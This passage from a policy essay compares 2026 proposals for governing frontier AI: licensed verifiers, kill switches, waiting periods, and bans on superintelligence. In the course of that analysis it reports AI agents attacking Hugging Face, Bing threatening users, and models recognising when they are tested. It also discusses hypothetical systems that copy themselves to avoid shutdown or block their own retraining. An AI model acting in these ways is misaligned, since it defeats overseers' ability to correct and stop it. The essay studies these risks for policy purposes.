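|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion developing AI | Publish and follow a safety framework; have a yearly audit; report catastrophic risks, including those from internal use |
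| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion developing AI | Have a licensed independent verifier assess its safety continuously |

The yearly audit checks only whether a company has followed its own framework, as in Illinois. The verifier has the harder job of judging whether the company's precautions are good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. This cost-benefit calculation is much like the timing inequality, but it must be made for every model, and nobody has a reliable way to estimate the probabilities. A very useful model could also pass despite a substantial risk.

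A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary, who could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a fresh finding. The company could demand a quick hearing at which the secretary would have to justify the order. A company that defied an order could be fined up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilful defiance would be a crime. Anthropic took in about $185 million a day in the third quarter of 2026, so the threat of prosecution may matter more than the fine.

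Supporters at the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) like this division of labour because specialist firms would compete to do the technical work, while the Commerce Department would license them and step in only when a danger was imminent. But each company would choose its own verifier and could pick a lenient one, as banks did with credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. The bill offers some protection by requiring verifiers to show that they are independent of the industry and allowing their licences to be revoked if models they have assessed turn out not to be safe enough.

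The bill requires a new under secretary of commerce to set its thresholds at the level that best captures dangerous developers, but allows the official only to raise them. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects to this restriction. As training methods improve, developers can get the same ability from less computation. A dangerous model could therefore fall below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and only Congress could bring it back under the law.

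The bill would also stop states from adding their own duties on transparency, outside auditing and verification, or incident reporting for catastrophic risk. Amodei wants federal law mainly to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a committee hearing in November and that the House could vote on a combined package in December, Saxena reported.

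The AI Kill Switch Act, from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, is much narrower. According to WLRN, it would require developers of advanced systems to maintain a working way to suspend or shut down those systems, which could include cutting off users. This precaution is worth taking because it would hardly slow development and bears directly on the risk of losing control of AI.

But a switch only helps if someone decides to press it. OpenAI's monitoring had flagged suspicious activity more than three weeks before staff connected it to the attack on Hugging Face, and nothing suggests that staff lacked a way to stop the agents. A developer's switch also can't stop a copy of the model running on someone else's computers, and a system that resisted being turned off, as Bengio fears, would have good reason to make such a copy.

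### Criticism that the rules are too weak

Mowshowitz supports Amodei's first two principles but doubts they would have any force. In the December issue of thezvi, he argues that the leading companies already test their models and allow outside tests, so a legal duty to test may change little. He says a risk report is only as good as the company's willingness to be honest, and he can't see how to write reporting requirements that a determined company couldn't game. Anthropic itself wrote one safety framework to comply with California's SB 53 and keeps another that it treats as its real policy. Evaluators embedded in the companies might help, but he says the companies haven't given them an employee's full access, partly to protect trade secrets.

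The best reply is to attach consequences to the reports. Under the FRONTIER Act, a bad enough assessment can lead to a suspension, and under Amodei's plan the government could refuse to let a company train or use a model. An official would still have to make a contested decision, because the science of measuring these risks is immature. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) supports that power despite seeing huge problems with it, because the alternative is to let companies judge their own risks.

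Eli Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI development, has a different objection. He argues that the proposals would delay AI development very little. He used the group's forecasting model to estimate how long each measure would delay various milestones. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, also used the group's model to estimate the effect on superintelligence.

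| Measure | Lifland's median estimates | Gould and Bostock's estimate for superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one training run | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities | – |
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research; about 4 weeks for automation of nearly all white-collar work | 37 days |
| 60 to 90-day wait | About 2 months for AI research; 3.5 to 5 months for white-collar work | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

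The six-week delay gains little because the company's other research continues in the meantime. The waiting period is limited in a similar way, because researchers use the previous model, which is only slightly worse, while the new one is unused. Waits add up over successive models, though, so 60 days can become 126.

Lifland calls the uncertainty in these figures high and thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of the training delay. He also assumes that the 60 to 90-day wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. The latter assumption is generous, because Amodei would apply the wait only to models with significantly greater abilities, and a company might avoid it by improving its models in many small steps. The two sets of estimates agree fairly well, but this is weak evidence that either is right, because both come from the same group's modelling.

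Even the largest estimate is well short of the extra year or two that Amodei said in September would greatly reduce the risk. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had compared the September plan to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After reading about the 14-day wait, he decided that the lower speed should have been 85 km/h.

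Amodei does have some answers. He offers the 14 days as a small first step and the 60 to 90 days as a starting point that an agency could lengthen. Gould and Bostock's estimate leaves out his fifth principle, which could require a company to stop for as long as its safety work lagged behind. The 2 to 3 days also don't measure everything Anthropic's training delay achieved, since fixing 18,000 security problems could make the next model safer even if it arrived at almost the same time. Lifland himself thinks the 14-day wait is useful practice. But nobody outside Anthropic can say how serious those problems were, and the fifth principle states no thresholds, so nobody can tell how much delay it would cause.

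In July, the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and seek an agreement with China during the pause, resuming slowly only if that failed. He would cap the computing power that companies may use for AI research, rather than block individual models until their safety catches up. Officials might find a cap easier to enforce, since they can count chips more reliably than they can judge whether a model is safe.

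Lifland and Amodei disagree mainly about how long it will take to learn to control superintelligence. If a year or two of careful work is enough, as Amodei believes, the United States could require that work by law and probably stay ahead of China. Lifland thinks it will take many years, far longer than the American lead, so a law in one country could do little more than provide time to negotiate.

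## The case for prohibiting superintelligence

Some people want governments to forbid anyone from building superintelligence because they expect that nobody will learn to control it for decades, so a law that delayed it by a few months would achieve very little. They include Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who set out the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and ControlAI, a campaign group that has briefed British parliamentarians.

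### Why they expect control to fail

Yudkowsky and Soares begin with how companies make AI. Engineers run a training process that adjusts billions of numbers until the model's answers score well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. Nobody can work out from those numbers what the model would pursue in new circumstances. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this process to evolution, which favoured human ancestors who left more surviving children. People ended up with a taste for sugar and sex, and then invented artificial sweeteners and contraception. A model trained to be helpful could likewise end up pursuing something else that coincided with being helpful during training.

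A developer can retrain a weak model that has odd aims, but a superintelligence with such aims could foresee the retraining and prevent it. It could be dangerous without hating anyone, since almost any ambitious goal takes energy and raw materials that people also need.

Yudkowsky and Soares think developers would get only one real attempt at making superintelligence safe, and they compare the problem to launching a space probe. Engineers can test every part on the ground, but the probe has to work where nobody can repair it, and space agencies have lost many probes. AI developers can safely test their methods only on systems too weak to escape, so the first real test comes with the first system strong enough to escape.

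Unlike evolution, developers can choose what to reward, look at the result and try again, which weakens the comparison. Today's models also mostly do what people ask. Yudkowsky and Soares don't find this reassuring, since a system that can't overpower anyone may behave well only because it has to. They may be right, but then good behaviour by weaker models could never count against their theory. Reliably reading a model's aims from its internal numbers would provide much better evidence, but researchers can't do that yet.

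Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, spoke in Westminster in September 2026, the day before an MP introduced a British bill to ban superintelligence. He said that without regulation, the best realistic outcome was a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, such as coordinated sabotage of power grids or the financial system. In the worse outcome, people would permanently lose control, according to Mynet's *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! “Çernobil boyutunda felaket” uyarısı geldi*, a Turkish news report.

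### Why they don't trust testing or pacing

Engineers can certify a bridge after a few load tests because they understand steel well enough to calculate how the bridge would respond to other loads. Nobody understands AI models that well, so a test mostly shows how a model behaves in that test. A pass would be even weaker evidence if a capable system recognised that it was being tested, as Cohen and his colleagues warned.

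A safety standard that looks strict for one model can also be too weak for a whole industry, because the total risk grows with the number of systems. Suppose each superintelligent system has a 5% chance of escaping control, independently of the others. With 20 systems, the chance of at least one escape is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If better testing halved the risk from each system, the total would still be about 40%. The assumption of independence favours the case for a ban, though. Companies train their models in similar ways, and if every system had the same flaws, the total risk would stay closer to 5%.

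Andrea Miotti, who founded ControlAI, also rejects pacing, writing in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that merely slowing down "would do nothing to mitigate the extinction threat". That is too strong, because extra years would reduce the danger if researchers used them well, and supporters of a ban need years themselves to negotiate a treaty. A better argument against pacing is that a waiting period ends on a set date, whether or not anyone has solved the problem.

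Some of the companies' own proposals set conditions. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that developers should have to show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each new threshold of capability (reported in Phillips, 2026, *Call Me A Radical*). In practice, this requirement could come close to a ban that lasts until superintelligence is safe. The remaining disagreement is about who judges the evidence and how strong it must be.

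Supporters of a ban don't want AI companies to decide for themselves when to pause. When Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their bill on 3 September, Sanders' office said major developers had promised to pause if their technology became hard to operate safely, but none had taken "meaningful steps" to do so, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. Three weeks later, OpenAI did briefly pause training of its most capable models.

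### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute published the best-known call for a ban, the Statement on Superintelligence, in October 2025. Signatories ask for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". Governments could lift it only after most scientists agreed that developers would build such a system safely and keep it under control, and only if the public strongly supported the project.

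Tens of thousands of people have signed the statement, including Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump; Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser; and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The institute's own polling found that 64% of people agreed with the position and 5% supported the status quo, according to thezvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. But the AI Policy Institute's later survey showed that support for a ban depends heavily on the alternative offered.

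The second condition is about consent as well as safety. In *the perpetual technological cage*, one signatory argues that without a global consensus, everyone would share the risks of superintelligence but not everyone would share the gains. Someone could accept this argument and still think researchers will solve the control problem.

The conditions are loose enough that someone who expects a solution in five years and someone who expects none for fifty can both sign the Statement. But it names nobody to decide when scientists agree or how to measure public support. A government that adopted the conditions as law would have to settle both questions, and a small group of dissenting scientists might be able to keep the ban in place indefinitely.

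### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The Sanders and Casar bill is stricter than the Statement because its ban on superintelligence is permanent, although a later Congress could repeal it. The bill would also pause work on other advanced systems.

The bill would permanently ban developing or deploying superintelligence. It would also restrict what its sponsors call "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive people, or modify the system's own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Casar said the bill was aimed at recursive self-improvement, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Critics call the bill too broad, partly because of the precursors. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’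 ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that AI already in use has traits the bill would forbid.

According to the Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the pause in the House version would generally apply to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws. Nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy one that wasn't already public. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, often for a particular job, so the pause would affect some ordinary product updates as well as new models.

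The pause would end once a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued safety rules. This would give a president a great deal of influence over the pause. A president who disliked the department could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, perhaps without meaning to, while one in a hurry to end it could appoint people willing to write weak rules.

After the pause, developers would have to submit plans before starting work on an advanced system and get approval before releasing it to the public. The department would monitor frontier systems throughout their development and use, and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as ignoring a command to shut down. It would also oversee the destruction of any superintelligence.

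A person who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, and others could be banned from the AI industry for ten years. The government could also force a company to dissolve and cancel its charter, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". These penalties would be much harder for a rich company to absorb than the daily fines in the FRONTIER Act. Sanders and Casar's summary of the plan, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, compares the prison terms to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

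The bill would also make it US policy to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world, through international agreements, work with allies and measures such as export controls. The new department would work with the State Department to pursue the agreements. The domestic ban would not depend on a treaty, and Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, objected to a compulsory American pause without one.

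Several current employees of AI companies support the bill. One of them, the Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz, said the most likely outcome of the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). ControlAI advised on the bill, but the Alliance for Secure AI, which also campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, declined to endorse it. Its head, Brendan Steinhauser, called for a "more measured approach".

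Sanders introduced the Senate bill, S. 5493, on 23 September, and Casar introduced H.R. 10538 in the House a day later. Both went to committee and will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat who helped introduce the House bill, wants the party to make a pause and a ban its top priority from the first day of the new Congress. Sanders repeated the demand on the Senate floor on 2 December and called AI a "national emergency".

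Democratic control in January won't necessarily help the ban much, because other Democrats have competing proposals. The ban isn't among the three serious frontier AI bills that Hashim, Irwin and Ford count in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Those are the revised FRONTIER Act, a draft called the SAFE AI Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. All three would let the government block dangerous models.

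Trump would probably veto a ban. He told the United Nations in September, "We will only encourage superintelligence." He uses the word to mean AI in general, so the remark isn't good evidence that he wants machines beyond human control, but he opposes the kind of restraint the bill would impose.

### The British bill

The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in the House of Commons on 8 September 2026. ControlAI wrote it with support from a parliamentary lawyer, Daniel Greenberg, according to the group's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The bill would prohibit developing, deploying and operating superintelligence, which it defines by the damage a system could do to the state's authority.

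The government would get powers to monitor and restrict "precursors" instead of imposing a general pause. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) explains that these are resources and inputs that could go into building superintelligence, whereas the sponsors of the American bill use the word for abilities that a model already has. An inspector could in principle check some inputs before a developer trained anything.

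More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back a bill to ban superintelligence, but the government said a ban wasn't the right approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government is considering narrower measures on national security risks.

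Sobel's bill is a private member's bill, meaning that an individual MP introduced it rather than the government. Such bills rarely become law, largely because Parliament gives them little time. The Commons scheduled the second reading, the first debate on a bill's principles, for 13 November. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* predicted that the bill would get little further without government support.

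A British ban would affect at least one leading developer, Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, but Google could move the work elsewhere. Miotti accepts that a national law can't stop other countries, and plans to use it to start negotiations. A guest commentary published by RUSI, a British defence think tank, also recommends a ban at home first and then a coalition of states. It argues that no government would gain from a technology that nobody could control. Sobel wants Britain to put AI safety on the agenda when it chairs the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027.

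### Earlier bans on technologies that were barely in use

Governments have occasionally banned a technology before it spread. In October 1995, countries meeting in Vienna adopted a protocol against laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. A Chinese company had recently offered one for sale, and the Pentagon cancelled a similar American weapon that year. More than 100 countries have since joined the protocol. Governments could accept it fairly easily because their armies had other ways to disable soldiers and could keep the lasers they used for measuring distance and guiding bombs. The protocol bans using or transferring these weapons but not developing them, and it has no inspectors.

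Human reproductive cloning is a closer comparison, because many countries outlawed it before anyone had done it. Scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in February 1997. Within a year the Council of Europe had opened for signature a treaty against cloning people, and in 2001 Britain made it a crime to place a cloned embryo in a woman, with up to ten years in prison. People had little to gain from breaking these laws, because Dolly was the only live birth from 277 attempts and few people wanted a cloned child.

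Nearly all governments opposed cloning babies, but the United Nations failed to agree on a binding treaty because some governments also wanted to forbid cloning embryos for research and others refused. They settled for a non-binding declaration in 2005. The Sanders and Casar bill has a similar weakness, since a member of Congress who would vote to ban superintelligence might not vote to stop other advanced AI work.

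| | Blinding lasers | Cloning people | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial value | Small | Small | Potentially enormous |
| Detection | Injuries would reveal use | DNA would reveal a clone after birth | Large data centres are visible, but the software they run isn't |
| Clarity of the line | Fairly clear: a weapon designed to blind permanently | Clear: placing a cloned embryo in a woman | Disputed |

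The biggest difference is commercial value. AI investors are counting on much more capable systems, so a ban on superintelligence would face pressure that the other two bans never did. Detecting a violation afterwards would also be much less useful. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui revealed that he had secretly helped to create gene-edited babies, despite wide agreement that nobody should. A court sent him to prison, and the practice didn't spread. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, nobody could punish the first person to build a superintelligence.

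These precedents show that governments can agree to give up a technology they have barely used, but they are poor evidence that governments would give up one they expect to bring them wealth and power.

### What a ban would cost, and whether it would hold

Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, said that banning advances in AI would be "a profound mistake" (ITIF, 2026). He argued that more capable systems could speed up medical research, raise productivity and lower families' costs. Miotti answers that a ban on superintelligence would not affect other AI, and Casar expects AI to bring medical breakthroughs even if the bill passes.

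That answer works better for the ban than for the pause, which would stop developers from improving many ordinary models. Even for the ban, its strength depends on how much weaker systems can do. The loss is small if they can cure most diseases, but if only a superintelligence could, a permanent ban would let many people die who could have been saved. The Statement's version would then be easier to defend, because governments could lift it once the danger had passed.

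Another objection is that a ban would give too much power to the state that enforces it. Officials would need to know who owned advanced chips and what the chips were used for. They could use that information against political opponents, or exempt their own military and leave the state as the only holder of the most dangerous systems. Supporters can reply that whoever controlled a superintelligence would have far more power than any inspector, and that inspectors would need to visit large data centres, not people's homes.

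The second part of that reply may not stay true. As training becomes more efficient, inspectors would have to watch smaller groups of computers. Yudkowsky and Soares already suggest international monitoring for anyone with more than eight of the most advanced chips of 2024. Lawmakers could limit the danger by applying the ban to the armed forces and intelligence agencies and requiring court approval for searches.

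Critics also warn that a ban would drive development underground. Training a frontier model takes so much electricity and so many chips that it would be hard to do in secret today, but modifying an existing model can take far less. On 1 December Amazon released Ergo, a large model that anyone can download and modify. A government could stop a handful of companies from training new models much more easily than it could find everyone modifying an existing one. If such modifications could produce superintelligence, a ban on large training runs wouldn't be enough.

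States can hide far larger projects than private groups can. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty against biological weapons, which had no inspectors, and then ran a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Supporters of a ban therefore want inspections and a credible threat against states that cheat. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the threat must include destroying an unauthorised data centre by military force if diplomacy fails. A great power might be able to threaten a small country this way, but threatening another nuclear power could start the kind of war a treaty should prevent. A worldwide ban would therefore need the willing agreement of at least the United States and China.

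## The case for waiting until the risks are clearer

Some people who expect AI to change the world still think governments should wait to impose binding limits until they know more. Most want governments to collect information, fund research and strengthen defences in the meantime, and object mainly to laws that restrict what developers may build or release.

### Rules written too early

Dario Amodei now campaigns for binding rules, so his doubts about early ones are worth taking seriously. They come partly from Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out precautions for models the company hasn't built yet. Amodei says such fixed lists have gone wrong more than once, both by missing some of the biggest risks and by putting as much as 95% of the compliance effort into minor requirements. He doesn't explain the figure, which is probably an impression rather than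 a measurement. But Anthropic had this trouble even though it knew its own models better than any legislature did. The same worry explains his mixed feelings about California's SB 1047.

A company can rewrite its policy when it finds a mistake, but Congress has to pass a correction through the same committees and votes as a new law, and may never do so. A 1986 American privacy law let investigators obtain emails more than 180 days old without a warrant, because people then rarely left messages on a server for long. Congress left the rule in the statute for decades, though a court limited the practice in 2010.

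Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, thinks experimentation is the best way to find out what AI is good for and what is wrong with it. He would let companies release new models and tolerate errors that are "small and diverse", provided people learn from them. Congress could set up regulatory sandboxes, where companies try out products under relaxed rules, and have a federal body compile reports on the results. Congress would also stop states from enforcing laws that treat the smallest chance of an existential disaster as grounds for extreme precaution.

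Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, describes a rule that might backfire. Legislators in Utah and Washington wanted companies that offer AI companions to remind users, as often as every hour, that they were using one. Nobody knew whether the reminders would work, and users might learn to ignore notices that mattered. Many such bills provide too little money or too few mechanisms to evaluate their effects. They also lack a sunset clause, which makes a law expire unless the legislature renews it. Frazier would reserve intervention for "proven, empirical risks at the frontier".

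Trial and error works for regulating companion chatbots because a legislature can notice a bad result and fix it. For superintelligence, it works only if the first serious errors are small, and supporters of early rules doubt they will be. Sunset clauses also weaken the case for waiting, because a bad early law that nobody revisits would still expire, for example after three years.

For hacking, the events of 2026 largely disproved the premise that nobody could tell what form the danger would take. Amodei says that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with exceptional hacking ability, convinced him it was time for binding rules, and a few weeks later OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The evidence on biological weapons and lasting loss of control still consists mostly of tests and forecasts. The break-in also gives some support to the case for waiting, since a law written in 2023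 would probably not have anticipated a thousand agents leaving one another messages.

Amodei's own change of position shows the risk of waiting. Early in 2026 he wanted to start with disclosure laws and use what they revealed to design stricter ones. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* objected that he also expected extremely powerful AI within a year or two, which left hardly any time for two rounds of lawmaking. By June he was calling for compulsory testing, and he feared that governments' first steps were already at least a year behind the technology.

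### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think there is more time than that. They set out their view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed the world over decades.

"AI as Normal Technology" separates three processes that people often treat as one. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, and then people and organisations change how they work to use them. Only the first can move at the pace of laboratory research. Factory owners gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first power station, because the gains came only when they redesigned their factories around production lines. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative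 AI, but so little that it accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours.

Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. One company's tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in the company's own tests, then missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. The developers had let it use information that would come too late for a useful prediction, including whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Hospitals that have had this experience are slow to let software make decisions.

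If harm arises when people put AI to use, governments can intervene at many points besides the developer's laboratory, and they can respond as problems appear. After the American stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators introduced new circuit breakers to halt trading. Rules written in advance can commit regulators to categories that make little sense later. A law that classes all AI in insurance or hiring as high-risk covers both a program that rejects applicants and one that only reads scanned forms.

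Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, add that social effects are harder to predict than technical progress. Their example is a five-year forecast written in 2021 by Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very rapid AI progress. The forecast proved remarkably accurate about the technology but mostly wrong about its effects on society. Few observers foresaw that chatbots would feed some users' delusions, and the AI manipulation of elections that many predicted hasn't happened.

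Instead of prediction, they favour resilience, a society's capacity to absorb harm and recover from it. This includes better computer security for hospitals and power grids, accident reporting and whistleblower protection. They oppose what they call nonproliferation, such as licences to build powerful models or bans on publishing weights, because the knowledge needed to build AI is already widespread and such limits get harder to enforce as training gets cheaper. A society that relied on these limits would also have few other defences if they failed.

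The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, predicts in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that AI will start improving itself in a loop within two to ten years, and that the resulting systems will make arguments about slow adoption irrelevant. In September 2026 Narayanan answered that automating individual tasks is a long way from automating a whole process. Many software companies now have AI write nearly all their code, but they still need engineers, and they release products only moderately faster. He expects research to go the same way, with people doing the parts that nobody can specify well enough to hand over. In Mounk's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan still expects the transformation to take decades.

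The economic half of the theory has held up fairly well. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (May 2026), the journalist Derek Thompson accepted it because unemployment was low and growth was average, but he was much more worried about hacking and biological weapons. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, conceding that slow adoption offers no protection against misuse, since a criminal doesn't have to reorganise a factory before doing harm. The risk of misuse depends instead on whether AI helps attackers more than defenders. They point out that programs for finding software flaws have outperformed people for years, were free to anyone, and became standard defensive tools. They also admit that attackers had the advantage for a painful period in the early internet.

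The same essay argues that a government measure needs the strongest justification when it acts on harms that have only been predicted, restricts companies instead of the people who misuse their products, and relies on emergency powers or executive orders instead of ordinary lawmaking. By this standard, it says, the voluntary review of new models needs relatively little justification. As a warning, the essay cites the American government's attempts to restrict encryption software, which later became the basis of online banking. However, courts and officials eventually lifted those restrictions, so the example also shows that a government can undo a bad rule.

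The Hugging Face attack is a harder case for Narayanan and Kapoor. OpenAI was testing the agents and no customer was using them, so a law on the uses of AI would not have applied. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that OpenAI neglected ordinary security. Their 2025 essay recommends giving an AI system access only to what it needs for its task, and under that rule the agents could not have reached the internet. But someone still has to require developers to take such precautions before release, and that means regulating development.

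Narayanan has moved some way towards this. In the September note he writes that people could lose control if AI research ran as a closed loop without them, and that regulating such a loop would be better than regulating computing power or superintelligence. That is fairly close to Amodei's proposal to keep new models out of AI research for a time. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, also supports laws that keep people in control of AI development, but he warns in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* that fear of self-improvement could lead lawmakers to treat any use of AI to improve AI as suspect.

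Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view will have failed if companies build and deploy "strong AGI" within ten years. They define this as AI that can do virtually everything people can, at least as well as the best of them, but faster and more cheaply. They also think they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. They set out these conditions in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, an essay they published in Asterisk with the *AI 2027* team in November 2025.

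A government that waited for either sign would be waiting for the thing it might want to prevent. The two teams also shared a forecast that could be tested sooner, that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had worked out a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous conjectures in mathematics, with the company's Claude model. The announcement helped to prompt the new warnings in Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. The proof makes the forecast look doubtful, at least in mathematics. But a proof needs no clinical trial or customers, so it is weak evidence about the outside obstacles on which Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends. AI research itself is a better test. In August they published an essay, listed in their *At a glance*, arguing from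 two case studies that AI agents couldn't yet do open-ended AI research.

### Preparing for AGI first

Leicht argues in *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy* that nobody can make good policy on superintelligence until AGI is in wide use. Before then, the public won't care enough for politicians to propose measures on the right scale, and experts won't know enough about how the technology will develop to get the details right. He still accepts that superintelligence could be extremely important, and that states could shape it because developing it takes so many chips and so much electricity.

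AGI could wreck the politics that good policy depends on. Office workers who lose their jobs might demand crude crackdowns. Countries without access to the best systems might feel cornered and attack a rival before it pulled further ahead, as Leicht thinks Japan did to Russia in 1904. Legislatures that struggled to understand social media would have to keep up with a technology that changes much faster. Leicht would therefore use the time before AGI to plan for job losses with unions and parties, spread access to AI around the world and bring more expertise into government, leaving specific plans for superintelligence until later.

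Part of this prediction has already failed, because politicians raised the subject earlier than Leicht expected. Members of two legislatures introduced bills to ban superintelligence in September 2026, before anyone had deployed AGI widely. In November Meta's chief AI officer, Alexander Wang, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving", and Common Dreams reports that this brought new demands for a ban from Congress. It is still unclear whether politicians can pass a good law on the subject, and so far they have passed none.

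Leicht also assumes a fairly long gap between AGI and superintelligence, probably years. He says his argument doesn't apply for anyone who expects a rapid intelligence explosion, so evidence of one would defeat it. Several forecasters shortened their estimates in November 2026. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz sees a substantial chance that a superintelligence able to fully automate AI research will arrive in 2027. If it does, the period Leicht wants to prepare for might last only months. His preparations would still be useful, but someone would need to have drafted the law already. A later section examines the forecasts.

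### How much evidence to demand

All these arguments assume that waiting will produce better information. In 2024 the computer scientist Rishi Bommasani and 16 colleagues, including Narayanan, argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. They wanted research on marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond that posed by existing tools. If a search engine gives a would-be poisoner the same instructions as a chatbot, the chatbot's marginal risk is small. Governor Gavin Newsom similarly appealed to evidence when he vetoed SB 1047.

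Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that a government demanding strong evidence before acting may never get it. AI companies hold much of the evidence. In February 2023, users found that Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes threatened them, and Microsoft fixed it without publishing a report on what had gone wrong. Company lawyers also advise engineers not to write down dangers they notice, because opposing lawyers could use the notes in court. A lack of evidence may therefore reflect a reluctance to record dangers. A good safety record can also mislead when the worst failures are rare, as with the space shuttle Challenger, which flew successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986.

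Casper and colleagues resolve this by distinguishing substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition labels is a process rule. They accept that ignorance can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules at once, because these produce the missing information.

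They list 15 such measures, including registering large models with the government, independent risk assessments, records of computing power, documented shutdown procedures and prompt incident reports. By their count in February 2025, the EU had nine fully in place and the United States had one, a government institute that studies AI. The state laws described earlier have since added several more.

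The paper is less convincing about its opponents' motives. It compares calls for more evidence to the tobacco industry's delaying tactics, and notes that five of the 2024 article's 17 authors had company ties the article didn't disclose. The article was later updated with a general note that some authors had other affiliations. The complaint about disclosure is fair, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong, and Narayanan wasn't one of the five.

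Casper and colleagues also treat the burden of unnecessary paperwork as close to negligible when developers only have to register. Amodei's experience suggests that a long list of required assessments can be a greater burden because it draws safety staff away from the risks that matter. According to Frazier, start-ups dispute that the revenue exemptions in the state laws spare them the burden.

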